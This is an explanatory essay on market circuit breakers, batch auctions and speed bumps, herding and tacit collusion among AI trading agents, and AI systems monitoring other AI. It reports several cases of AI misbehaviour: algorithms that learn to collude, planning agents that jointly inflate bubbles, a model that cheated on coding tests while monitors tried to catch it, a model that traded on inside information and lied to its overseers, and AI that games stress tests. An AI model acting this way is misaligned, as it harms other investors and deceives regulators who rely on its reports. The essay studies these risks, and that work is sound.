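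Many of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by trading one against the other. That morning they often could not, because the fund was halted while the shares in its basket traded, or those shares were halted while the fund traded. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by about a quarter at its low, while the index itself fell by about 5%. Small investors whose brokers automatically sold for them at that moment lost far more than the market had fallen.

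Each pause worked as designed, but pausing hundreds of linked securities at different times broke the links that keep their prices aligned. The same may have happened between the futures and share markets in 2010. Exchanges have since changed how shares reopen. If the auction price would be too far from the last band, the listing exchange extends the pause by another five minutes and widens the range of prices it will accept. This makes an extreme reopening price less likely, but linked securities can still pause at different times.

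### Selling before the door closes

China's stock exchanges introduced a market-wide trading halt on 4 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. On the first day, the index fell 5% early in the afternoon and reached the 7% limit about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, the first halt came 13 minutes after the opening, and the index reached the 7% limit about a minute after trading resumed, so the market traded for only about a quarter of an hour that day. The securities regulator suspended the rule that evening and acknowledged that the rule had drawn prices towards the threshold.

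As a price nears the level that triggers a halt, anyone who may need to sell has a reason to sell immediately, which brings the halt closer. This is called the magnet effect. China's design made it worse by leaving only two percentage points between the first and second thresholds, compared with six in the United States. An investor who wanted to sell after the first halt could see that trading might stop again within minutes, this time for the rest of the day.

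*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and colleagues, shows in a mathematical model how this can happen even if nobody panics. The model has two groups of investors, one more optimistic about shares than the other. The optimists borrow to buy more shares, which is manageable while the market is open because they can sell a little whenever the price falls. But someone with $100 of her own and $400 of borrowed money in shares loses everything if the price drops by 20% while she cannot trade. So as a halt approaches, the optimists must sell until they have only what they can safely hold through it. They have to sell to the pessimists, who pay only what they think the shares are worth. The price therefore falls further than it would have without the rule, it swings more on the way, and the market is more likely to reach the threshold. The effect is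 strongest when the pessimists hold only a small share of the wealth, since without the rule they would have had little influence on the price.

The model leaves out program errors and any benefit from having time to think, so it can show the harm a halt does but not whether what people might do with the time would outweigh it. The March 2020 working group looked for a magnet effect and did not find one. Both results may be right, because a 7% move is far from an ordinary day's trading in the United States, whereas the Chinese index came near a 5% move quite often in that period.

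*How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), by Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath, has the best evidence on pauses in single shares. It uses Nasdaq order-book data and a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in shares subject to pauses with the change in comparable shares that were not. This separates the effects of a pause from those of the price move that led to it. Pauses broke the price trend, and prices afterwards reflected the available information better. But the pauses did not calm traders, as volatility rose and the gap between the best bid and offer widened.

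A burst of trading after a halt suggests that pauses don't calm the market, but it is less of a concern for human oversight. A trader who spends five minutes learning that a rumour was false will come back with a different price, and the market adjusts to that price through heavier trading. The research cannot show whether people at the firms used the time to find faults, because exchanges record prices and orders, not conversations on a trading floor. Nobody has measured this benefit, though it matters most for oversight.

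### An auction ten times a second

A market could instead run slowly enough that traders no longer profit from being faster than others. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed this in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They compared the price of E-mini futures in Chicago with that of SPY, a fund tracking the same index, in New York. The two prices move together over minutes but not over a few milliseconds, so a fast enough trader can briefly buy the cheaper one and sell the other. Competition cut the typical duration of these opportunities from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit on each stayed about the same.

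They blame the rule that exchanges handle orders one by one as they arrive, and propose frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange collects orders for, say, 100 milliseconds without showing them to anyone, then finds the single price at which supply meets demand. Everyone who trades gets that price, and orders that arrive in the same interval count as simultaneous.

In the earlier example, a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at £10.01 when news lifts their value to £10.05. In today's market, the first program to arrive buys them all and gains £40, even if it beats the next by only five microseconds. In a batch auction, the market maker usually has time to cancel the offer before the interval ends. If it is too slow, several fast firms bid for the shares, and arriving first doesn't help any of them. They have to outbid one another until the price is close to £10.05, so the market maker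 sells at about the right price and the fast firms gain almost nothing.

A small advantage in speed matters only if the news arrives just before the end of an interval, so late that one firm can react and another cannot. If the firms are δ apart and the interval is τ, the chance of this is

δ / τ = 5 microseconds / 100 milliseconds = 1 in 20,000

A firm that spent millions to gain five microseconds could use that advantage on only one piece of news in 20,000, and even then it would have to outbid any equally fast rival.

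### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a simpler way to limit races between traders. IEX, a US exchange that opened as a trading venue in 2013, sends every incoming order through a coil of about 38 miles of optical fibre, which delays it by 350 microseconds. Many orders on IEX have prices pegged to the best prices on other exchanges. IEX receives those prices without the delay, so it updates the pegged orders before a fast trader's order can reach them at an outdated price.

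Both designs remove a reward for speed, but neither gives a person time to decide. Budish and his co-authors suggested holding auctions about every tenth of a second, partly because ordinary investors would not notice the wait. The chess grandmaster's 650 milliseconds would span more than six of these auctions, or about 1,900 of IEX's delays.

| Measure | Length | What a person can do in that time |
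|---|---|---|
| IEX's speed bump | 350 microseconds | Nothing |
| Proposed batch auction | 100 milliseconds | Nothing |
| Taiwan's auctions before March 2020 | 5 seconds | Press a stop button, if she already suspects a fault |
| Pause in one US share | 5 minutes or more | Check her own firm's orders and data, and call a colleague |
| US market-wide halt | 15 minutes | Confer with other firms and officials |

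Taiwan's stock exchange is the largest market to have run on batch auctions all day and then stopped. It shortened the interval between auctions in steps to five seconds, then switched to continuous trading, the norm abroad, on 23 March 2020. The exchange had run auctions for decades without their causing trouble, so a large market can clearly run on them. It is hard to tell from a simple before-and-after comparison whether the switch improved prices, because the switch came in one of the most turbulent weeks for world markets in years.

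### What slowness costs

Investors dislike waiting because prices move while they wait. A person would need about five minutes, at the least, to think. If auctions took place that often, an investor would wait two and a half minutes on average. By the earlier square-root calculation, a share whose price varies by 30% a year would typically move by about 0.16% in that time, or 16 cents on a $100 share. That is far more than the usual gap between the best bid and offer. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, the typical move would be about a third of a cent.

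A market maker who has just sold a fund and needs to buy the underlying shares can't hedge until the next auction. Prices may move for or against her in the meantime, and she will charge customers for that risk. If a rival exchange still trades continuously, her customers may go there.

Supporters of batch auctions answer that the present system also makes trading more expensive, because market makers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices to cover what they lose in races. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimated from the London data that ending the races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. Fast traders' profits come at other traders' expense, so the argument is sound for auctions held many times a second. It does not apply to the five-minute auctions that people would need to have time to act.

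A delay can also favor some traders if their orders are exempt from it. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying orders by a random one to three milliseconds, but firms could post quotes through a special type of order that avoided the delay. A market maker could therefore see trades elsewhere and withdraw her quote before a delayed order reached her. *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), by Haoming Chen, Sean Foley, Michael Goldstein and colleagues, found that the change helped the firms quoting prices on Alpha but raised trading costs in the Canadian market as a whole.

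Exchanges have little reason to adopt the version that works. They earn money by renting space next to their matching engines and selling fast data feeds, and both would be worth less if speed mattered less. NYSE American, another US exchange, copied IEX's delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later.

### A halt for faulty AI

All the trading halts now in force respond to price moves, whether people or algorithms caused them. In her Sintra speech in June 2026, Breeden asked whether markets also need a safeguard, like a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would restrict or halt trading across the whole market if malfunctioning AI set off a collapse. She also raised two other possible remedies, making sure that markets with AI agents are resilient enough and building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. She said the question for financial stability was no longer only whether firms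 use models well, but whether the system can observe and contain what the models do.

Seers, who covered the speech for Reuters, called it a potential shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April the Bank had already rejected a parliamentary committee's view that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and had described the scenario analysis and simulations it was running. Those simulations may eventually show what a dangerous pattern looks like. Breeden's speech did not say what would trigger the switch, who would control it or how anyone would identify orders that came from AI, and she has since acknowledged that no blueprint exists.

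Her wording leaves open whether the switch would stop all trading or only trading by AI. If it stops all trading when prices fall far enough, it is an ordinary market-wide halt. Britain doesn't have one and could benefit from it, but such a halt need not involve AI. The hard questions arise if the switch depends on AI being at fault.

#### What would trigger it?

A person or program would have to conclude within minutes that AI was the cause. The SEC and CFTC staff took nearly five months to publish their account of the flash crash, and nine months after the Treasury market's upheaval, investigators still could not attribute it to one cause. An automatic detector would be quicker but would make mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that faulty AI causes 5 in every 100 sharp falls, and that a detector correctly flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Over 100 falls, it would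 raise about 14 alarms, of which only four or five would be correct.

False alarms would matter less if the response were mild, such as a cap on order size instead of a halt. The magnet effect suggests that traders who know the trigger will sell before it fires, and AI agents can learn a published trigger too. A secret trigger would avoid this, but firms could not prepare for it.

#### Which orders come from AI?

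A trading halt that applied only to AI would be hard to define. Firms in the EU already have to label which algorithm is behind an order, but not every algorithm is AI. If a language model recommends a sale, a fund manager approves it and a simple program with fixed rules splits it into small orders, a regulator might or might not call that AI trading, and the fund would have a strong incentive to say it wasn't. The Dutch regulator found in 2023 that machine learning is widespread in ordinary algorithmic trading, so a broad definition would shut out many of the market makers whose quotes everyone else relies on, while frightened people kept selling. In the flash crash, prices fell furthest after automated traders had withdrawn.

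Letting the machines submit only orders that reduce their risk would not solve this, because selling in a crash usually reduces the seller's risk.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's annual symposium at Jackson Hole, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents. He calls this asymmetric understanding and concludes that it calls for segmented markets that preserve a human fallback. If agents could trade only on certain venues, an official could close those venues and leave people trading on the others, without having to identify which orders came from agents. However, the market on each side would be thinner. Traders who keep prices in line between the two sides would also have to be fast, so they would probably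 be machines, and closing the AI side would stop them from doing this just when it mattered.

#### Who would hold it?

Exchanges apply today's trading halts by rule, so nobody has to make a judgement under pressure. A switch that depends on a diagnosis would need someone with the authority to make that diagnosis. The SEC can suspend all trading on US exchanges for up to 90 days if it notifies the President and the President does not object, but it has never had to decide within five minutes whether a model was malfunctioning. A central bank sees more of the financial system than an exchange does, but has less experience of running markets minute by minute.

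The company that supplies the model could act fastest by cutting off access, but it does not know what positions its customers hold and cannot reach models that firms run on their own computers. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the US government quickly order the shutdown of AI tools that may threaten the public. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in Congress in July after OpenAI admitted that its models had gone out of control and hacked a large store of computer code.

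Switching off a model is much blunter than stopping its orders. If 50 firms use the same model to manage their hedges, switching it off leaves all 50 with half-finished hedges at once. Firms would need people or simpler programs ready to take over. Slides for Brunnermeier's Jackson Hole talk list a "kill switch illusion" under the heading of dependence on AI, and the point appears to be that a switch offers no protection if it is too disruptive to use. This may be less of a problem now than it will be later. According to HeadTopics' *Bank of England warnt vor Risiken autonomer KI in der Finanzstabilität*, a German summary of a newspaper report, 86% of surveyed financial firms used AI but did not yet consider it critical to their business.

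#### How far would it reach?

A US share trades on more than a dozen exchanges and on many private venues. The limit up-limit down rule can cover them all because, under an SEC-approved plan, one central system calculates the price bands and one exchange declares the pause. No such arrangement spans countries. If British officials stopped AI orders in London, a New York firm's agent could still sell index futures in Chicago. If it had been selling those futures to hedge shares it was buying in London, the halt would leave it with only the futures half of the trade.

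EU law offers a limited model for letting people decide whether a trading halt spreads. When a trading venue that matters for a share's liquidity halts trading in it, the venue must notify its regulator so that the authorities can decide whether other venues should halt too. But this process is only as fast as the agencies can consult each other. Breeden looks to the G7 group of large economies and the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and regulators from many countries, for cooperation on AI, but neither can order an exchange to stop trading.

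#### Testing before rules

On 30 September 2026 Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, said formal regulation might well come in time but was not the place to start. According to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*, he wrote that "understanding, testing and establishing credible points of intervention must come first". *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026), in the trade publication Central Banking, presents this in its headline as a call for a kill switch, but a point of intervention can also be something smaller.

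Some of these points already exist. For example, British trading venues and firms have the power to cancel unexecuted orders. Regulators could rehearse using these powers on several firms at once. Staff at each venue and firm would time how long it takes to find the right orders, stop them and hand the open positions to a person. The rehearsal would not require a definition of AI, and it would show whether a quarter of an hour is enough time for these steps.

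## What goes wrong when many firms' AI systems react to one another?

Rehearsals of that kind prepare regulators for a day when some firm's AI has plainly malfunctioned, but a market can also fail when every system in it is working. A firm's gateway adds up only that firm's positions. An exchange sees the orders that reach it, but not the reasons for them or what the senders hold elsewhere. If ten funds each hold a sensible amount of the same share, none of their controls will detect that together they hold more than the market could absorb in a week.

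According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, warned in November 2026 that widespread use of autonomous AI systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave firms and regulators less time to respond. The committee thinks this could happen even if each system does what its owner intended.

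When many firms' AI systems react to one another, they could herd, with many making the same trade at the same time. They could also learn to collude by discovering through trial and error that they earn more when none of them competes hard.

### How one model's opinion becomes a price fall

Suppose ten funds each hold £200 million of one company's shares, half of what their own limits allow. All ten license the same language model to read the news. One morning the model rates a story about the company as bad, and every fund's agent sells £40 million of shares within the same minute. Each order passes its own fund's checks, but the sales total £400 million, and buyers will take that many shares at once only at a much lower price.

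The fall then brings more selling. Some funds reach their loss limits. Others bought with borrowed money and have to sell to repay their lenders. Still other agents treat a falling price as a reason to sell. If each fall of 1% leads to sales that push the price down by a further r%, those sales lead to others, and an initial fall of x grows to

total fall = x × (1 + r + r² + …) = x / (1 − r)

In a hypothetical example, each fund that sells as the price falls adds 0.1 to r, and the news alone would have lowered the price by 2%.

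| Funds that sell as the price falls | r | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% |
| Five | 0.5 | 4% |
| Eight | 0.8 | 10% |
| Nine | 0.9 | 20% |

Adding the ninth fund doubles the fall, although it is no larger or riskier than the other eight. Its risk manager couldn't discover this by studying her own positions, because the effect depends on what the other eight funds will do. The formula is too simple to describe a real crash, in which bargain hunters start buying at some point, but the steepening near the end of the table doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

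In August 2007, before anyone traded with AI agents, one or more large portfolios run by quantitative models had to sell in a hurry, and heavy losses spread to many similar funds that had no formal connection with the sellers, as Aldridge and Krawciw recount. The funds were linked only by the prices of the shares they all held. People had designed those funds' strategies separately, but agents that share a model or a news feed would probably be more alike, and a fund may not know which of its rivals use the same supplier. When Aldridge and Krawciw simulated crowding between two agents, the risk of both suffering a large loss together rose from 39.2% to 79.3%. Their data are synthetic, so the figures illustrate a way to measure the danger but are weak evidence of its size in real markets.

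Buying AI systems from different suppliers may not do much to stop firms from reacting alike. When Wang and Saxena showed a fake headline to three commercial language models, all three sold everything.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that AI may either raise systemic risk or stabilise the financial system, depending partly on strategic complementarities. These are situations where each participant gains more from an action when more of the others take it. Selling before a crash is an example, because an AI system that concludes others are about to sell has a good reason to sell at once.

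### Do language models follow the crowd?

According to a July 2026 opinion column in Advisor Perspectives, some early research suggests that AI agents could collude and manipulate markets, while other early research suggests they might act more rationally than people, which would make prices more accurate and dangerous bubbles rarer.

Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee's *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025) supports the more hopeful view. They repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding, using language models in place of human volunteers. Each participant in these experiments receives a private, imperfect hint about an asset's value, sees how others have traded, and then chooses whether to buy or sell. The models relied mainly on their own hints and made more rational decisions than people had. If many investors took advice from such models, fewer might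 buy a share merely because others were buying it.

But Hansen and Lee could also make the models herd by explicitly telling them to maximise profit, since copying others is sometimes profitable. Most trading firms would give an agent roughly that instruction.

Other experiments have produced bubbles, in which a price climbs far above what the asset is worth. *Machine Spirits* (2026) describes a test with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model whose step-by-step reasoning a user can switch on or off without changing anything else. Markets of these agents formed bubbles in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off, although 90% of the agents still made provably biased forecasts with it off. A firm might well switch reasoning on to analyze company accounts better, and it would not discover the effect on the market by testing its agent alone.

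In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI agents traded over many rounds of a simulated auction and wrote down their plans before each order, so researchers could compare their reasoning with their trades. The agents tended to sell shares that had gained, keep those that had lost, and expect recent price changes to continue, as human investors often do. Price bubbles shrank when researchers rewrote the prompts to suppress particular biases and grew when the prompts encouraged them.

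These results are more compatible with Hansen and Lee's than they seem, because a trader can ignore the crowd when she has information of her own and still assume that a rising price will keep rising. But the results do undermine the idea that language models will be calmer traders by nature, since people can produce either kind of behaviour by changing a setting or a few lines of text. Each firm controls only its own agents' settings.

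### Runs on a fund

Even perfectly rational agents can bring down a fund. Suppose 100 investors each hold £1 in a fund whose assets will grow by 10% over the next month. Anyone may take out £1 today, but to raise £1 in a hurry the fund has to part with £1.20 of assets. If n investors leave, each one who stays receives

1.10 × (100 − 1.2n) / (100 − n)

If ten investors leave, those who stay get about £1.08 each, which is more than they would have got by leaving. If 50 leave, those who stay get 88p. Leaving becomes the better choice once more than 31 investors leave, so either decision can be sensible, depending on what each investor expects the others to do.

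In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper published in May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues studied a game of this type with AI investors. Some of the investors were Q-learning algorithms, which start with no knowledge and learn from the payoffs of their own past choices, and others were language models. The two kinds behaved differently in the same game.

The Q-learning investors coordinated well, but often on the wrong outcome, such as everyone leaving early. When the fund's assets might default, they withdrew too often, which made the fund more fragile. The language models worked out the structure of the game and stayed closer to what economic theory recommends, but they disagreed about what would happen, so they were harder to predict as a group. According to an interview about the study by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), language models are the safer choice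 for stability because they don't overreact and the risk of a run rises smoothly as the fund's assets become harder to sell.

A group of investors may be easy to forecast because its members reliably rush to withdraw their money, and a supervisor can't tell whether she is dealing with such a group unless she knows what kind of AI each investor uses. The same applies to AI agents that move people's bank deposits.

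### Learning not to compete

Suppose two trading firms each calculate that a share is worth 12p more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares either firm buys raises the price by 1p. For simplicity, both pay the final price.

| What the firms do | A buys | B buys | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8p | £160 | £160 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6p | £180 | £180 |
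| A breaks ranks | 4,500 | 3,000 | 7.5p | £202.50 | £135 |

Both firms do better if they both hold back, but each can gain by buying more while the other holds back. If they met only once, they would end up competing. If they meet repeatedly, each can hold back as long as the last price rise was modest and compete hard after a large one. Breaking this rule then earns a firm an extra £22.50 today and costs it £20 in every later round. That doesn't pay if the firm values a pound in the next round at more than about 53p today, and a firm that trades thousands of times a day values it at almost a full pound. Economists call this rule a price-trigger strategy, and two people who agreed to follow it would be colluding.

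Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether algorithms could reach the same outcome without any agreement. In their simulated market, a new asset trades in every period, and at least two speculators know its true value. Noise traders buy and sell at random, while another group of investors ignores news and buys more as the price falls. A market maker sets the price to keep down both its pricing errors and the cost of holding shares.

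Each speculator is a Q-learning algorithm that sees three numbers: the last period's price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. It can't see the other speculators' orders or send them messages. It keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of how much each possible order x is worth in each situation s, and after every trade it updates one entry:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × best Q in the next situation]

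Here π is the profit the algorithm has just made, ρ is the value it places on future profits, and α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The algorithm usually picks the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random to see what happens, and it does this less often over time.

Early on, large orders earn the most because the other algorithms are still trading more or less at random. As the randomness fades, all of them place large orders, prices move a lot and profits shrink. Occasionally, an algorithm places a small order at random after a modest price move and learns that this earns more. Once all the algorithms have learned this, their small orders keep price moves modest, so they continue to place small orders. They still favour large orders after a large price move, so any algorithm that goes back to large orders sets off a period of hard competition, which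 acts as a threat that nobody programmed.

This works only if firms can tell from the price what the others did. In the example, a rise of 7.5p where 6p was normal could mean that a firm stopped colluding or that noise traders bought 1,500 shares. Dou and colleagues found price-trigger collusion where noise trading was low and many investors ignored news. In other conditions the algorithms still earned more than they would have under competition, but for a different reason.

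Suppose an algorithm values a large order at £200 and a small one at £180, and gives each new result a weight, α, of 0.1. If bad luck with noise traders turns the next large order into a £400 loss, the estimate for large orders drops to £140, ignoring future profits. The algorithm switches to small orders and rarely tries a large one again, so it doesn't find out that it was unlucky. If luck had instead brought a profit of £800, the estimate would have risen to £260, the algorithm would have kept placing large orders, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back down. Because only the pessimistic mistakes last, the algorithms can all end up trading cautiously, and then they all profit. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price trigger.

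Under both mechanisms, higher collusive profits went with lower liquidity and less informative prices. In the two-firm example, the price moves two-thirds of the way to the asset's true value if the firms compete and only half if they hold back. Both kinds of collusion were stronger when there were fewer speculators. Less noise, however, strengthened price-trigger collusion and weakened the kind that comes from biased learning, so a rule that made prices more informative could reduce collusion from biased learning while making price-trigger collusion worse.

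As with spoofing, the usual limits wouldn't catch an algorithm that colludes in this way, and a person approving each order would see only cautious trading.

### Is it collusion?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) argues that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means having a secret agreement. Dou and colleagues rule out any agreement, communication or intent in their own summary.

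He has a point about the biased learners, whose behaviour does not depend on any threat of retaliation. Dou and colleagues concede that earlier researchers might not have called this collusion. The objection is weaker for the price trigger, where each algorithm holds back because trading more aggressively would lead to retaliation. Other investors lose about as much in both cases. The label matters legally, because competition authorities look for communication or shared intent. They would find neither here, so the conduct remains largely outside current law, according to Dou and colleagues.

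### Agents that plan ahead

The Q-learning speculators react to the current situation. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, which Winston Dou presented in March 2026, examines speculators that work out how their trades today will change tomorrow's market. The paper's market also includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who would normally correct wrong prices but have limited means to do so.

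If a few speculators buy a share worth £10 at about the same time, the price might rise to £10.40. Positive-feedback investors see the rise and buy too, taking the price to £11. The speculators sell to them on the way up and keep selling, and the price drops back to £10. Speculators can also profit in the other direction by selling first and buying back cheaply. One speculator acting alone may be too small to start the rise, or may lose out if the others sell first, so the profit depends on the speculators both buying and selling together.

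In slides for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, Goldstein (2026) describes planning algorithms that learned to create bubbles by trading aggressively together and then cause crash-like reversals by unwinding their positions together, which made prices more volatile. Aldridge and Krawciw add that this strategy emerges when positive-feedback trading is strong. They also describe work by Dou and others in which learning arbitrageurs with imperfect information sometimes failed to coordinate, which steadied prices, and sometimes learned to ride a bubble together.

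Speculating agents that plan are therefore a different threat from funds that share a model. Those funds sell at the same moment because they receive the same input, so giving them different models or data might help. Planning agents coordinate because it is profitable, so they could do it even if their models had nothing in common. They also need buyers, which in 2026 could easily include private investors' agents if these buy whatever has been rising.

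### What the Bank of England says

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). His May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall 2024), had already explored two ways in which firms' use of AI models could endanger financial stability. He was more measured in October 2025, when he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, though herding was a possible one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

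The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that recent incidents have further illustrated the difficulty of "aligning and controlling both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". The summary links this difficulty mainly to cyber and operational risks and to firms' growing reliance on common technologies and suppliers, so this is not a finding that trading agents have begun to herd or collude. According to Business Quarter, the committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited and wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority and independence.

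That order is reasonable if regulators can see the authority growing. In an April letter to members of parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England said the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly. The committee had asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

Part of that work is Project Logos, an experiment with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In the experiment, agents built on language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. According to Breeden, the aim is to learn which aspects of an agent's design could drive herding, and the project could also explore the remedies she raised at Sintra. The partners have not announced any results.

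### How far to trust a simulated market

Nobody has publicly documented trading algorithms that taught themselves to collude in a real market, and most of the evidence on AI herding also comes from simulations. Dou and colleagues' simulations are strong evidence that such collusion is possible, because it survived across a wide range of market conditions and learning settings. By July 2025, the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, had invited them to revise and resubmit the paper. It is much harder to say how often such collusion would happen outside the laboratory.

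*Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) notes that most research on learning algorithms in economics and finance uses Q-learning with a table of estimates, an old and simple method. Dou and colleagues chose it because it is transparent and underlies many stronger methods. Their system follows three changing quantities, but a real trading system would follow hundreds and would probably use a neural network. These differences could make collusion harder or easier to learn. The planning results suggest that more capable algorithms may find more profitable ways to coordinate, though one line of research is limited evidence.

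The algorithms also learn under conditions that a firm would be unlikely to allow in live trading. The rules of the simulated market never change, and the algorithms can place random orders for as long as they need to. If learning took a million trades, an algorithm that traded once a second during US market hours would need about 43 trading days. The market would change in that time, and the random orders would cost real money. Firms avoid this by training their algorithms on past data or in their own simulators, where rivals' algorithms are absent. The absence of rivals may be the best reason to doubt that the price trigger will emerge by itself, at least until firms let their systems keep learning in live trading.

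Language models' training data include descriptions of famous crashes and probably of the experiments that researchers now repeat with them, so an agent in a bubble experiment may be reproducing those descriptions. The agents also can't lose their jobs, as human traders can. Twenty runs with Qwen3-14B reliably show how that model behaves with those instructions, but they are not equivalent to twenty markets full of different traders, and a newer model could behave differently.

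Some evidence from outside finance supports the simulations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only where both had apparently adopted the software. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how the stations set prices, and they couldn't see how the software worked. The comparison with finance is also limited, because petrol stations can see each other's prices, whereas a speculator has to guess its rivals' orders from a noisy market price.

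A similar test in finance would need records of which firms use learning algorithms and when they started. Researchers could then check the simulations' predictions, for example that prices reflect information less well where a few such firms dominate. Six firms dominated the races in the London data on high-frequency trading, so at least some markets are concentrated enough to be worth checking.

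Some precautions make sense even if the simulations are wrong. The Advisor Perspectives column recommends prudent limits on borrowing, because investors who owe less are less likely to have to sell when prices fall. If such a limit halved what each of the ten funds adds to r, from 0.1 to 0.05, then with nine of them selling, the 2% fall would grow to about 3.6% instead of 20%, whatever had made the first agent sell.

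## Can AI systems watch other AI systems on people's behalf?

A limit on borrowing protects a market even if nobody understands the agents trading in it. But catching collusion, or noticing that thirty banks are about to sell the same bond, requires interpreting what the agents are doing, and people cannot read that many decisions at that speed. Some therefore argue that only other software is fast enough to supervise these agents.

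Pre-trade controls are also software, but they only compare numbers. A position limit can't detect that a small order is part of a spoofing scheme. An AI system that examines the order, the reasons for it and the orders around it might be able to, but its results would be less certain because it can make bad judgements.

### A judge inside the firm

Suppose a fund's AI agent reads that a company is under investigation and decides to sell 40,000 of the company's shares. Before the order goes out, the fund's software sends it to another model, along with the fund's holdings, the client's instructions and the agent's reasoning. That model can let the order through, block it or send it to a person. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body for market regulators, calls this "AI as a judge" in a May 2026 report, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop*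 (2026). Some IOSCO members are already experimenting with it, and the report notes rising concern about who controls such systems and who is responsible for them.

Using a large language model to check each decision adds a second or more. That delay hardly matters if the trading agent took a minute to work out the trade, but it is too long for high-frequency trading. A much smaller model could be fast enough, though it would have little information beyond the order's price, size and timing.

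Having an AI judge approve another model's decisions doesn't put a person back in the loop. Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services* sets out IOSCO's four levels of human involvement, and an order that one model proposes and another approves falls in the lowest, "human-out-of-the-loop". But the judge can pick out the decisions that a person should review. In October the Financial Stability Board advised firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Ordinary code can apply a trigger such as "any sale above £5 million", but "any trade that doesn't fit what the client asked for" requires a system that can read the client's instructions.

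Some of the best measurements of one model watching another come from programming. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), an older OpenAI model monitored a more capable one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's written reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions. This is encouraging because it suggests that a weaker model can monitor a stronger one. But cheating on a coding test is more clear-cut than market manipulation, where the same order can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose.

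Some vetoes require more than spotting a violation. In the AllPath trial, Zhang made every veto himself, mostly based on where he thought prices were heading. To make the same vetoes, an AI judge would have needed its own view of the market, and nobody would know whether to trust that view over the agent's.

### What supervisors have to work with

In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, describes financial supervisors who still work from PDF reports, database extracts, inspections and conversations. The firms' systems write the reports and also search for the most profitable way to meet the requirements that the reports measure. This search works well on the rules for individual banks because they are public and change slowly.

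Suppose a stress test estimates what a bank would lose if shares fell by 30%, and the loss must stay below £100 million. A bank with £300 million of shares reports a loss of £90 million. Its AI then finds that the bank can earn £5 million a year by insuring someone against a jump in the gold price, which could cost it £200 million. The test doesn't cover gold, so the reported loss falls to £85 million even though the bank has become much riskier. Danielsson calls this "adversarial compliance", because the most damaging gaming stays within the law. Bankers found such gaps long before AI, but software can search far more combinations. If firms use similar systems, many may end up with the same hidden exposure.

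He also argues that the usual penalties don't deter a model, which doesn't fear jail or a lost bonus. His example is an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which a language model told to obey securities law and maximise profits traded on inside information, then lied about it to its overseers. An authority that relied on the system's own account of its trades would not have found out.

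### Asking the banks' systems directly

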